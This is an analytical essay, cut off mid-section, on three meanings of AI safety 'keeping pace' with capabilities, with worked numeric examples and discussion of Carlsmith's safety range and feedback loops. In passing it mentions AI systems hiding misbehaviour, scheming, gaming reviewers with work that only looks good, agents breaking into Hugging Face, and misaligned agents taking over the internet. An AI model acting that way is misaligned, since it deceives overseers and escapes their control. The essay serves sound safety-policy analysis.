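# What it means for AI safety to keep pace with AI capabilities: relative and absolute conceptions

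## Three things "keeping pace" can mean

AI safety is the field of building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems without causing serious harm. AI capabilities are what these systems can do, from writing software to carrying out a cyberattack. Company executives, government institutes and researchers often say that safety must "keep pace" with capabilities, but rarely say what that would require. People use the phrase in at least three ways: safety must advance as fast as capabilities, the gap between the two must stop growing, or a certain amount of safety work must be finished before AI systems become dangerous. The same ten years may count as a success on one reading and a failure on another.

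### The two kinds of research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes capability research as training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. He describes safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Both run on the same specialised chips, so a company that gives more computing power to one has less for the other and for its paying customers.

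Alignment is the main part of safety research, and it is far from finished. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that the leading companies have not yet found a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. OpenAI argued in a 2023 statement that talking about safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, since its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that a chatbot that does what its developer intends is both a better product and less likely to cause an accident. So some research adds to both totals, and how much it adds to each is a matter of judgement.

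According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research must demonstrate what nobody can make the system do. A capability researcher would welcome a score of 99.9% on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), but an alignment researcher would be more interested in the other 0.1%. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suspect that safety will be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If a system hides its misbehaviour, a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that it behaves better or that it has got better at hiding.

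### What AI now does in both

Chan and colleagues count both safety and capability work as AI research and development (AI R&D), which they divide into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems can already help with parts of this work, and at the leading companies they do a great deal of it. Pistillo and colleagues collected the companies' own figures. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. The companies publish these figures voluntarily, and each uses its own measures. The figures also cover AI R&D in general, so readers can't tell how much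 of the help went to safety.

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research that people would otherwise do. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists jobs that AI systems already do in this area: grading other models' outputs during training, labelling the artificial neurons inside a network, and monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Anthropic went further in August 2026 and had Claude run a whole research loop. For each of ten types of alignment failure, such as privacy violations, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model and tested the result. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that the result covers only tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and that it may not carry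 over to open-ended research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a possible future in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next, and people hand over a larger fraction of the work each time. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, the existing agents can do the extra alignment work it requires. AI could then speed up both alignment and capabilities research. Whether safety would be keeping pace depends on what "keeping pace" means.

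### The three meanings

Official uses of the phrase do not settle what it means. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised to drive investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement", where "it" could mean the research or the investment. Chan and colleagues use the phrase to compare safety research with capability research, and also to compare people's ability to oversee AI R&D with the speed of that R&D. Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's admission that there is much more to do before its alignment training keeps up with the growth in its models' capabilities. The word "growth" suggests a comparison of speeds. But a company that has no reliable alignment method today could improve its training as fast as its models' capabilities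 grow and still not have one.

In the rate sense, safety keeps pace if it advances at least as fast as capabilities over some period, such as a year or one generation of models. OpenAI asked for a little more than this in 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Keeping pace in this sense depends only on the two speeds, not on how far behind safety started or how much safety people will eventually need.

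The gap meaning measures how far capabilities have come minus how far safety has come. Safety keeps pace if that gap stays the same or shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise writes the gap as capability minus control.

On the threshold meaning, safety keeps pace if people finish enough safety work before AI systems become capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he argues for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Capability research matters here only because its speed determines how much time people have to finish that work.

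The rate and gap meanings are relative because they measure safety against capabilities. The threshold meaning is absolute, since it measures completed safety work against the amount needed by a deadline.

### Notation

A few quantities are enough to state all of this exactly.

Capability progress is how far AI systems have advanced in what they can do. For the sake of argument, this report treats it as a single quantity, although a real model can be superb at coding and poor at something a child finds easy. Carlsmith makes the same simplification in a companion essay, where he concedes that capability is extremely multi-dimensional but thinks his model extends naturally to that case. Safety progress is how far people have advanced in their ability to build and run AI systems without catastrophe. Most of it comes from alignment research, but it also includes better ways of restricting what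 a misbehaving system can do.

The safety requirement is the amount of safety progress needed to develop systems of a given capability at a tolerable risk. It normally rises with capability. Gan's paper measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the monthly danger of catastrophe. In its scenario, if there were no safety knowledge, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator allows, so the requirement for that model is about 5.8 halvings. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the "alignment burden", which is the resources needed to bring a model of a given capability up to a safety target with a stated method. A better method lowers the alignment burden, but inventing that method is part of the safety requirement.

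A dangerous capability threshold is a capability level at which a system could cause catastrophe unless people have done particular safety work. Slack is the calendar time between finishing that work and reaching the threshold, and it is negative if the work is late.

In symbols, write C for capability progress, S for safety progress, R(C) for the safety requirement at capability C, and C* for the threshold. Let T<sub>C</sub> be the date at which C reaches C*, and T<sub>S</sub> the date at which S reaches R(C*). Then safety keeps pace

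- on the rate meaning, if dS/dt ≥ dC/dt, where dS/dt and dC/dt are the speeds of S and C;
- on the gap meaning, if C − S does not grow;
- on the threshold meaning, if slack, T<sub>C</sub> − T<sub>S</sub>, is zero or more.

Carlsmith calls the most powerful systems a developer has built so far its "capability frontier", and the most powerful systems it could handle safely its "safety range". In terms of R and S, the safety range is the highest C for which R(C) ≤ S. The main game, as he puts it, is to keep the frontier inside the range.

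The units here are illustrative. No agreed scale measures alignment progress in units of capability, so C − S can't yet be measured. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this about their own formula and treat it as conceptual shorthand until both terms have comparable definitions. The threshold meaning doesn't need such a scale, because S and R(C*) are amounts of the same thing and slack is measured in years. It still isn't easy to apply, because someone has to estimate how much safety work the threshold requires and how fast people can do it. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

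### A running example

Suppose a dangerous capability threshold is 10 years away at today's speed of capability research, and the safety work it requires takes 8 years at today's speed of safety research. The safety work would be done 2 years before the threshold is reached, so slack is 2 years.

If we count both kinds of progress from today, with one unit of each equal to a year's progress at its present speed, then C* is 10 and R(C*) is 8. In year 8, C and S both reach 8, so the safety work is complete while the threshold is still 2 units away. Safety has kept pace in all three senses: the speeds are equal, the gap has stayed at zero, and slack is positive at 2 years (though it would be 1 year if both kinds of research ran twice as fast). The equal speeds and zero gap follow from our choice of units, but the example can still show how the verdicts change when something else in the story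 changes.

Ten years is a round number, not anyone's forecast. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Readers who find his timeline more plausible can replace years with months without changing the arithmetic.

Suppose the danger threshold turns out to be a capability of 6 instead of 10, while the safety work still takes 8 years. Both speeds are unchanged, and the gap is still zero when AI systems reach the threshold, so safety has kept pace perfectly on both relative meanings. But in year 6 people have done only 6 of the 8 units of work. Slack is minus 2 years, and developers can build a system that they do not know how to make safe.

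Safety can also fall behind capabilities and still be ready in time. Suppose the threshold is 10 again, and only capability research runs a fifth faster, at 1.2 units a year. The gap between capabilities and safety widens every year, reaching 1.6 units when the safety work is complete after 8 years. On the relative meaning, safety fails to keep pace throughout. But AI systems don't reach the threshold until 8 years and 4 months, so the work is done four months early. That counts as keeping pace on the threshold meaning, though the margin is thin given how rough any such estimate would be.

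The rate and gap meanings led to the same answer in each of these stories, and they always will if both quantities share a unit and their speeds are compared at every moment. They can lead to different answers when people measure speed in percentages, as they commonly do for anything that grows. If capabilities start at 20 and safety at 10 on a new scale, and both double over the same few years, their percentage growth rates are identical. Safety has then kept pace under the rate meaning, measured in percentages, but not under the gap meaning, because the gap has grown from 10 to 20.

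## The first meaning: safety advances at least as fast as capabilities

The main attraction of the rate meaning is that people can apply it today, without estimating how capable AI systems must become before they could cause a catastrophe or how much safety work that level will require. Nobody knows either of these, and the threshold meaning requires estimates of both. A funder choosing between two research proposals can ask which would do more for safety relative to what it does for capabilities, and a company can ask the same when it divides its chips between teams.

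Simple algebra strengthens this case. If we measure both kinds of progress from today, and each unit of capability progress comes with r units of safety progress, then safety will have advanced by r × C* when AI systems reach the threshold C*. Raising r increases that amount whether C* is near or far, so someone with no idea where the threshold lies still has a reason to raise r, as long as doing so doesn't use up calendar time that some of the safety work needs.

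The rate view also allows for research that advances both safety and capabilities. If the same experiments often produce both kinds of progress, as OpenAI said in 2023, a blanket ban on advancing capabilities would rule out much useful safety work. A rule about the ratio would permit that work when it advances safety enough relative to capabilities.

### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that bans would work because governments probably can't stop everyone from developing a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. With something like self-replicating nanobots (microscopic machines that copy themselves),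 a single breach of a ban could be terminal. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes the proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

Bostrom asks for more than equal speed. He calls developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so increases its lead over potential enemies. For nanotechnology, he also wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the offensive versions. This is a deadline, so it belongs to the threshold meaning. People who cite him in support of a pure comparison of speeds leave out part of what he wrote.

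Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues noted when they announced their own paper on the concept that people now typically use it to argue about catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI and biotechnology. In AI, it favours alignment research over research that only makes models stronger, but the two are hard to tell apart.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) collects cases where sorting technologies into defensive and offensive goes wrong. In 2002, Bostrom's own list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would include it today. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make the country behind it readier to strike first. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are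 obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Rather than abandon the concept, he wants independent evaluators to keep re-checking which technologies belong under it.

This weakens the claim that anyone can apply the rate view today. The funder with two proposals needs to know how much each would add to safety and to capabilities, though not where the threshold is.

### OpenAI's ratio, then and since

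In a 2023 statement, OpenAI called for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. It also called for independent audits before companies release new systems. It said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for training, and that coordination to slow down at critical junctures would probably be important.

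OpenAI mainly hoped that gradual release would let developers and the public learn from each system before a stronger one arrived. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, replied that this reasoning supports a much slower schedule than OpenAI's. He argued that a company following it would release one system, then wait until alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

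OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, sets no target for the ratio. The company is looking for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. If such methods work well enough, some of the extra safety progress will come from the stronger models themselves. But OpenAI concedes that nobody has yet proven that greater intelligence can help align a superintelligence. It also concedes that it has yet to fully understand or measure how capabilities, safety and alignment relate, so it would be hard to hold the company to a ratio.

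The tone had changed by September 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind* on the same day. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* quotes his view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He called for mandated safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. A safety bar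 is an absolute standard because a developer either meets it or doesn't, however fast its safety research is improving.

### Which rate?

OpenAI's 2023 request could refer to either the ratio of total safety to total capability or the ratio of the speeds at which they advance. Suppose safety stands at 10 units and capability at 20, and each gains 10 over the next year. The ratio of the totals rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, while the ratio of the speeds stays at 1. Even when the ratio of the speeds rises, safety may still advance more slowly than capabilities. If safety went from a tenth of the speed of capabilities to a fifth, the ratio would double, but safety would still be falling further behind.

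People also use "rate" for different quantities. One is effort, meaning money, staff, chips and hours of AI labour. Effort is the easiest to count, but it is an input to research, not a measure of progress. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of AI use increased. The tasks that AI systems can't do take up more and more of the researchers' time, and a shortage of chips can delay everyone. Similarly, a company that doubles its safety budget may not learn twice as much about safety.

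The rate meaning is about how much closer people get each year to being able to run AI systems without catastrophe. This progress is much harder to measure than effort, so people are tempted to report effort instead.

Safety can also grow faster than capability in percentage terms while falling further behind in absolute terms. Suppose safety stands at 10 units and grows by 50% a year, while capability stands at 100 and grows by 20%. Over the next year, safety gains 5 units and capability gains 20. If both percentages held, safety would catch up after about ten years, which would be too late if AI systems reached a dangerous threshold in year three. A company that says its safety research is growing faster than its capability research could be talking about any of these quantities, so readers need to know which one it means.

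### Barak's slope

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) makes a version of the rate argument that avoids some of this trouble by comparing alignment with the level that rising capabilities require. He writes that models have so far become better aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of how they should behave, but that this improvement has not matched the higher stakes. Models are still vulnerable to people who try to trick them, are sometimes dishonest, and still exploit loopholes in how developers score their work. Much of his own research aims to make what he calls the "alignment line" steeper.

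A better-aligned model can do more harm than its predecessor if people use it more. Suppose one model misbehaves seriously in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and people give it a million tasks, which makes 1,000 incidents. Its successor misbehaves at half that rate, but people give it ten million tasks because it is more useful, which makes 5,000 incidents. Each incident may also be worse if people now trust the model with bank accounts or power stations. The successor is better aligned by any ordinary test, but it would have had to misbehave at a tenth of the first model's rate to keep the number of incidents the same.

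Barak complains that S is rising with C, but less steeply than the safety requirement, R(C). This comparison seems better than the plain rate meaning because it accounts for how much safety each new level of capability needs. But it also has some of the difficulty of the threshold meaning, because someone has to estimate R. Barak calls his graphs fake and describes the post as an overview of his intuitions.

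He disagrees that alignment is already good enough for an automated alignment researcher to take over and finish the job. He thinks the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend, including among large numbers of agents working together, and that finding them will take repeated rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. AI can help with those experiments, but people can't simply wait for it to solve alignment, because in the meantime they will keep deploying it in more dangerous settings, including capability research.

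The good news, Barak says, is that models don't yet show much sign of scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims) or colluding with each other, so developers can use models to monitor other models, and alignment has kept improving beyond the point where human supervision alone would be enough. He warns that if models did start to scheme, people would struggle to measure alignment, let alone improve it.

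He doubts that a pause in AI development is feasible, or that governments would use the time well. Anyone who shares those doubts has few options other than speeding up safety progress.

### Two units for one

Researchers whose work advances both safety and capabilities sometimes defend it by arguing that a project is good on balance if it yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress.

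The running example shows the appeal of this meaning. The threshold was 10 units away, 8 units of safety work remained, and both fields moved at 1 unit a year. A project that immediately contributes 2 units of safety and 1 of capability would leave 6 years of safety work and 9 years until AI systems reach the threshold, so slack would grow from 2 years to 3.

Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how fast the two fields are moving without it. Write v<sub>S</sub> and v<sub>C</sub> for the yearly speeds of safety and capability. A project that adds a units of safety and b units of capability changes slack by

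a/v<sub>S</sub> − b/v<sub>C</sub>.

The first term is the time the project saves on the safety work, and the second is how much sooner it makes the threshold arrive. Slack grows only if a/b is greater than v<sub>S</sub>/v<sub>C</sub>. A project that advances safety by two units for every unit of capabilities therefore increases slack if safety and capabilities would move at the same speed without the project, leaves it unchanged if safety would move twice as fast, and reduces it if safety would move three times as fast. People who make the argument need to say what the ratio of the two speeds is without the project.

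The formula also treats all units of safety work as interchangeable. Critics object that the two units gained are often work that extra researchers could have done later, while the slowest work most needed the time that was lost.

### Twice as fast and still late

Suppose capability is 40 units short of the threshold and gains 10 a year, while the safety work requires 100 units and people complete 20 a year. Safety advances twice as fast as capability, which more than satisfies the rate meaning. But AI systems reach the threshold after four years, when people have completed only 80 of the 100 units. The remaining 20 take a fifth year, so slack is minus one year.

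A ratio of 2.5, which is 100 divided by 40, would have been enough. Developers could reach it by speeding safety up to 25 units a year. They could also slow capability to 8 units a year, which would put the threshold in year five, just as the safety work is complete. But calculating this ratio means estimating how far away the threshold is and how much safety work it requires, and the rate view was attractive because it didn't need those estimates.

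Part of the trouble is that "twice as fast" depends on the units. If we measure the same safety work in larger units, so that the threshold requires 40 of them instead of 100, safety gains only 8 a year against capability's 10. Safety now correctly appears slower than capability. But again, we have to know how much safety is required before we can choose the units that give the right result.

Even a ratio that rises every year may not be enough. If safety gains 20 units in the first year and then 21, 22 and 23, the total after four years is 86, which is too little. Gains of 20, 25, 30 and 35 would total 110, and the work would be done in time, but both paths satisfy OpenAI's 2023 request.

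People who hold the rate view can reply that they meant a rising ratio as a guide to action, not a guarantee. A funder or research director can use it to decide which way to shift effort when nobody can say how much will be enough. OpenAI's requests for audits and possible slowdowns, in the same 2023 statement, fit this reading. A higher ratio does help in the example. At a ratio of 2.4, people would have done 96 units instead of 80 by the time AI systems reached the threshold.

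How much safer the extra 16 units make us depends on what kind of work is missing. If each piece of safety work removes some of the danger, as in Gan's model, where safety knowledge is measured by how many times it halves the risk, then 96 units is a good deal safer than 80. Barak's view that the field isn't waiting for a single clever idea supports the same conclusion. But if the last 4 units include something the rest depends on, such as a way to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, then 96 may be little better than 80. A developer deciding whether to train the next model has to know which of these is true, and can't learn that from the ratio.

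## The second meaning: the gap stays constant or shrinks

The gap between safety and capabilities depends on where each started as well as how fast each improves. Suppose two companies both improve their safety work exactly as fast as their models' capabilities. One has always been able to manage the risks of its models, while the other's safety work began five years behind. If we compare only speeds, the companies look equal, even though the second is still five years behind.

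If safety keeps pace whenever the difference between safety and capability stays constant, both companies still qualify, since a constant difference only requires the two to advance at the same speed. So we also need to ask how large the gap is and which one is ahead. When someone claims that safety is falling behind, as Dario Amodei has, it matters whether they mean a difference, a ratio or a delay, because one of these can grow while another shrinks.

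### Difference, ratio and lag

The difference is capability minus safety, and the ratio is capability divided by safety. The lag is how long ago capability was at safety's current level, as when people say safety is a year behind.

Suppose capability stands at 100 and safety at 50 on some common scale, and both double every year. The difference is 50 and the ratio is 2. Capability was at 50 a year ago, so safety lags by 12 months. After another year, capability is at 200 and safety is at 100. The difference has doubled to 100, but the ratio is still 2 and the lag is still 12 months.

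Now suppose AI speeds up both kinds of research, so that capability and safety each double every 3 months. The ratio stays at 2, but the lag falls to 3 months because safety now takes only 3 months to reach capability's current level. A company could announce that it had cut its safety lag by three quarters, even though safety was still one doubling behind capability.

If the lag stayed at 12 months at the new speed, safety would be much worse off. After a year, capability would be at 1,600 and safety at 100, where capability stood a year earlier, making the ratio 16. Safety would have doubled once, as it would have without help from AI. The lag could therefore hold steady at one year even if capability research went four times as fast and safety research didn't speed up at all.

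A constant difference is much harder to achieve. If capability doubles from 100 to 200, safety has to triple from 50 to 150 to keep the difference at 50.

| | Capability | Safety | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 12 months |
| In a year, if both double yearly | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 12 months |
| In a year, if both double every 3 months | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 2 | 3 months |
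| In a year, if capability doubles every 3 months and the lag stays constant | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 | 16 | 12 months |
| In a year, if capability doubles yearly and the difference stays constant | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1.33 | 5 months |

When both quantities double every d months and the ratio between them is k, the lag is d × log<sub>2</sub> k. This is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a slowdown can lengthen the lag. If both capability and safety slowed to one doubling every two years, the ratio would stay at 2 but the lag would eventually rise to 24 months. Safety would appear to have slipped by a year, even though it was still one doubling behind and people had more calendar time at every stage.

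The lag does have the advantage of not depending on how we number the levels of capability. If we relabelled 50, 100 and 200 as 2, 3 and 4, the differences and ratios would all change, but capability would still have reached safety's present level 12 months ago. To estimate the lag, we only have to work out which past systems people could handle safely today, and when the most powerful of those was new.

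### The frontier and the safety range

All three measures require a common scale for capability and safety, which doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith's capability frontier and safety range avoid this problem because both are defined in terms of capability. The frontier is the most powerful system a developer has built, and the edge of the safety range is the most powerful system the developer could handle safely, so the two can be compared directly. "Powerful" covers what a system can do and what people give it access to.

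Suppose the frontier is at 100 and the safety range reaches 110, and both advance by 10 a year. The margin stays at 10, and the developer can always handle what it builds. Now suppose the frontier is at 110 and the range reaches only 100. The gap also stays at 10, but the developer can never safely handle its best model. Even if the gap shrinks, a catastrophe could happen before it closes. If the range advanced by 12 a year instead of 10, it would take five years to catch up. A constant gap of 10 may also become more dangerous over time, since a more powerful system can do more damage if it escapes control.

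Whether a developer is inside its range doesn't depend on how the gap is measured. The difference is above zero, the ratio is above 1 and the range lags behind the frontier when, and only when, the frontier is beyond the range. So two people who disagree about whether the gap is growing can still agree about whether a developer is inside its range, if they know roughly where the frontier and the range are.

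Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak flashlight to find it. The lamp stands for safety progress, which extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely. The flashlight stands for risk evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. The explorers also need the self-control to stay where they are until they have cleared the way, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. He leaves open where the safe range ends today, and notes that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might not set a limit at all.

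### Two feedback loops

AI systems can help push both the frontier and the safety range outward. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capabilities feedback loop, people and AI systems build a more capable system, which then does better work on the next one. In the bad case, this loop quickly drives the frontier outside the safety range, and people lose control.

The AI safety feedback loop starts with AI systems that people can already use safely. These systems help with alignment research, testing, computer security and monitoring for rogue AI. That work extends the safety range, so people can safely use more capable systems, which are more help with the same work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it, for instance by helping governments verify an agreement to slow down. A drawback of restraint is that safety researchers don't get more capable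 AI help while the most capable systems aren't improving.

A toy calculation, which isn't Carlsmith's, suggests that a developer outside its safety range will find it increasingly hard to get back inside. Suppose the frontier and the range each advance every year by a tenth of the level of the AI systems working on them. Capability researchers use the most powerful systems available, while safety researchers use only systems inside the safety range. If the frontier is at 100 and the range reaches 110, both groups use systems at level 100, so the frontier and the range both advance by 10 and the margin stays the same. But if the frontier is at 110 and the range reaches only 100, the frontier advances by 11 and the range by 10. The gap grows from 10 to 11 after one year and 12.1 after two. The ratio stays at 1.1 and the lag at one year, so safety keeps pace on both measures while the developer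 remains outside its range.

Carlsmith is especially interested in a range of capability he calls the "sweet spot", where AI systems can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can only slow down for a limited time, he thinks there is a case for doing it there. An earlier pause would give researchers less help from AI, and during a later one they would be working with systems that could take over.

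He isn't sure that developers will benefit from a sweet spot. Systems that are useful enough may already be too dangerous, or frontier systems may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to get much done. People may also fail to get the systems to do the useful work. And developers who rush toward the point of danger while promising to slow down at the last moment give others reason to doubt that they will. Slowing down earlier might make it easier to slow down again later, because governments and companies would have had practice.

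### More than one kind of capability

The frontier and the range are points on a line only if capability is a single quantity. *Bounded AI might be viable* instead describes a space with a dimension for each capability and places the main catastrophic risks at certain combinations of capabilities. Suppose we score systems from 0 to 10 on planning and on hacking, and a developer can safely handle any system except those that score above 6 on both. A system that scores 10 and 5 is inside the safe region, while one that scores 7 and 7 is outside it, even though its total is lower.

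Carlsmith thinks his model extends to such cases, and this seems right for judging whether a system is safe, since the aim is still to avoid unsafe regions. But the size of the gap remains undefined, because there is no single distance between a system and the edge of an unsafe region unless someone decides how many points of hacking count as much as one point of planning. A developer could also make its next model more capable in one respect without getting any closer to danger.

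Carlsmith himself has since argued, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that thinking in terms of one kind of capability can mislead people about what restraint involves. Developers could build narrower or less independent systems that might still provide many of the benefits of more dangerous ones. He expects the trade-offs to be worse than the keenest supporters of such systems hope, but a developer near the edge of its range might be able to change direction instead of stopping.

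### What a developer could do and what it does

A reader whom Carlsmith addresses as John accepted the single line as a reasonable simplification, but objected that "safety range" was unclear. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right according to the best current understanding. John doubted that any company of more than about ten people had ever managed this in a new field. It could also mean what the company could deploy safely given how well its staff actually coordinate, or what it could aim for in practice without everyone dying.

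Whether safety is ahead of capabilities can depend on whether we measure what researchers know how to handle or what a company can handle in practice. Suppose a company's frontier system has a capability level of 100. Its researchers know how to handle systems up to 120, but its teams sometimes skip checks or misconfigure the monitoring, so in practice it can handle only 90. Safety is then 20 ahead by the first measure and 10 behind by the second. More alignment research might raise the 120 without raising the 90.

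Carlsmith replied that he had already listed this distinction among the complications he left out. He had tried more complicated versions and decided that the simple one was worth the loss of detail. He also thinks the model works with any standard of safety, such as a given probability of failure. That helps with how safe is safe enough, but someone still has to say whether the company's own mistakes count towards that probability, and they should count if the question is whether a catastrophe will happen.

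John also asked whose range and whose frontier we mean, since humanity's survival depends on every developer. One company could stay well inside its range while a less careful rival, with an equally capable model but weaker methods, was far outside its own. An average gap across the industry would hide this. Carlsmith agrees that different developers have different ranges, and that each may take more risks because it fears the others will gain an advantage.

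John's last objection was to treating the two lines separately, since the same work often moves both. He suggested tracking their average and their difference instead, perhaps on a logarithmic scale, where a constant difference means a constant ratio. Carlsmith admitted that the lines aren't independent but didn't see how this would help. It wouldn't help decide whether a developer is inside its range. It matters more for claims that the gap is growing, because in the example where both quantities double yearly, the ordinary difference grows while the logarithmic one stays constant.

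### Whether the safety loop exists

Some critics accept that AI speeds up capability research but deny that safety has a comparable loop. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2024 that the plan is backwards because developers must solve alignment before they can use AI systems safely and effectively. As of early 2024, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought people should first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. Other critics argue that any advance that makes AI systems better at safety research will help capability research at least as much, so safety will stay at a disadvantage unless capability progress stops.

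One reason to expect a disadvantage is that alignment researchers may have no safe way to find out whether their ideas work. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a capabilities research idea is hard to judge by itself, but its effects eventually show up in benchmark scores or profits. Alignment researchers can't test an idea by deploying a superintelligence and correcting it if it turns out to be misaligned, because the failure would be catastrophic. They can use safer substitutes, such as human reviewers' judgments of alignment research, but an AI system trained to satisfy reviewers may learn to produce work that only looks good.

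*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this could go catastrophically wrong even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. Their work could contain systematic errors that nobody notices, and people could combine even correct results into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. The developer would then believe its safety range had grown when it hadn't. This may be worse than having no safety loop, because a developer that knows its safety range isn't growing has a reason to stop.

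Carlsmith's sweet spot partly answers the objection that alignment has to come first. If a system has no way to disempower humanity, people can use its work without having solved alignment. They would still need to check that work, and Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and using it to help automate the rest. AI systems could also do useful safety work outside alignment research, such as helping to secure the world's software, and people can verify some of that code mathematically.

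There is now some evidence that AI can do part of this. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with automated research in which the best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure without making the models less capable. The improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't help with safety until people have solved alignment. But a loop also requires the improved models to do better safety work on more powerful successors, and the experiment didn't test that.

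Even with a safety loop, safety could progress too slowly to keep up with capabilities. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will be able to automate capability research much earlier than the work that safety needs. If safety can't benefit from AI labour to a comparable degree, he expects developers to quickly end up with systems they can't control, unless they greatly restrain capabilities for a long time.

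## The third meaning: enough safety work is finished before a dangerous threshold

Even if the safety loop runs slower than the capabilities loop, the necessary safety work could still be finished in time if there is little enough of it or the danger is far enough away. Suppose a developer is about to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and we know how much safety work it requires and how much people have done. Nothing else about the past would help us judge whether to go ahead. The system is equally dangerous whether safety research sped up or slowed down over the previous decade, and whether the gap grew or shrank. This is the main argument for the threshold meaning, though speeds and gaps still help people predict whether the work will be done in time.

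Muehlhauser and Salamon gave an early version of this view in *Intelligence explosion* (2012). They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI might well follow, and that it could destroy everything we value if nobody controlled it. They wanted progress on safety to outpace progress on capabilities so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. On this view, the relative speed of safety progress matters because the work has to be finished before someone builds unsafe superhuman AI.

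### What counts as enough

People who talk about "solving" alignment have in mind a problem that can be finished, as some engineering problems can. Error-correcting codes let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal, and once engineers had invented them, they could reuse them with little effort wherever the problem came up. Fire-resistant materials also work in buildings much larger than the ones they were first used in. If alignment is like this, the safety requirement stops rising at some level of capability, and the work is finished once people meet it.

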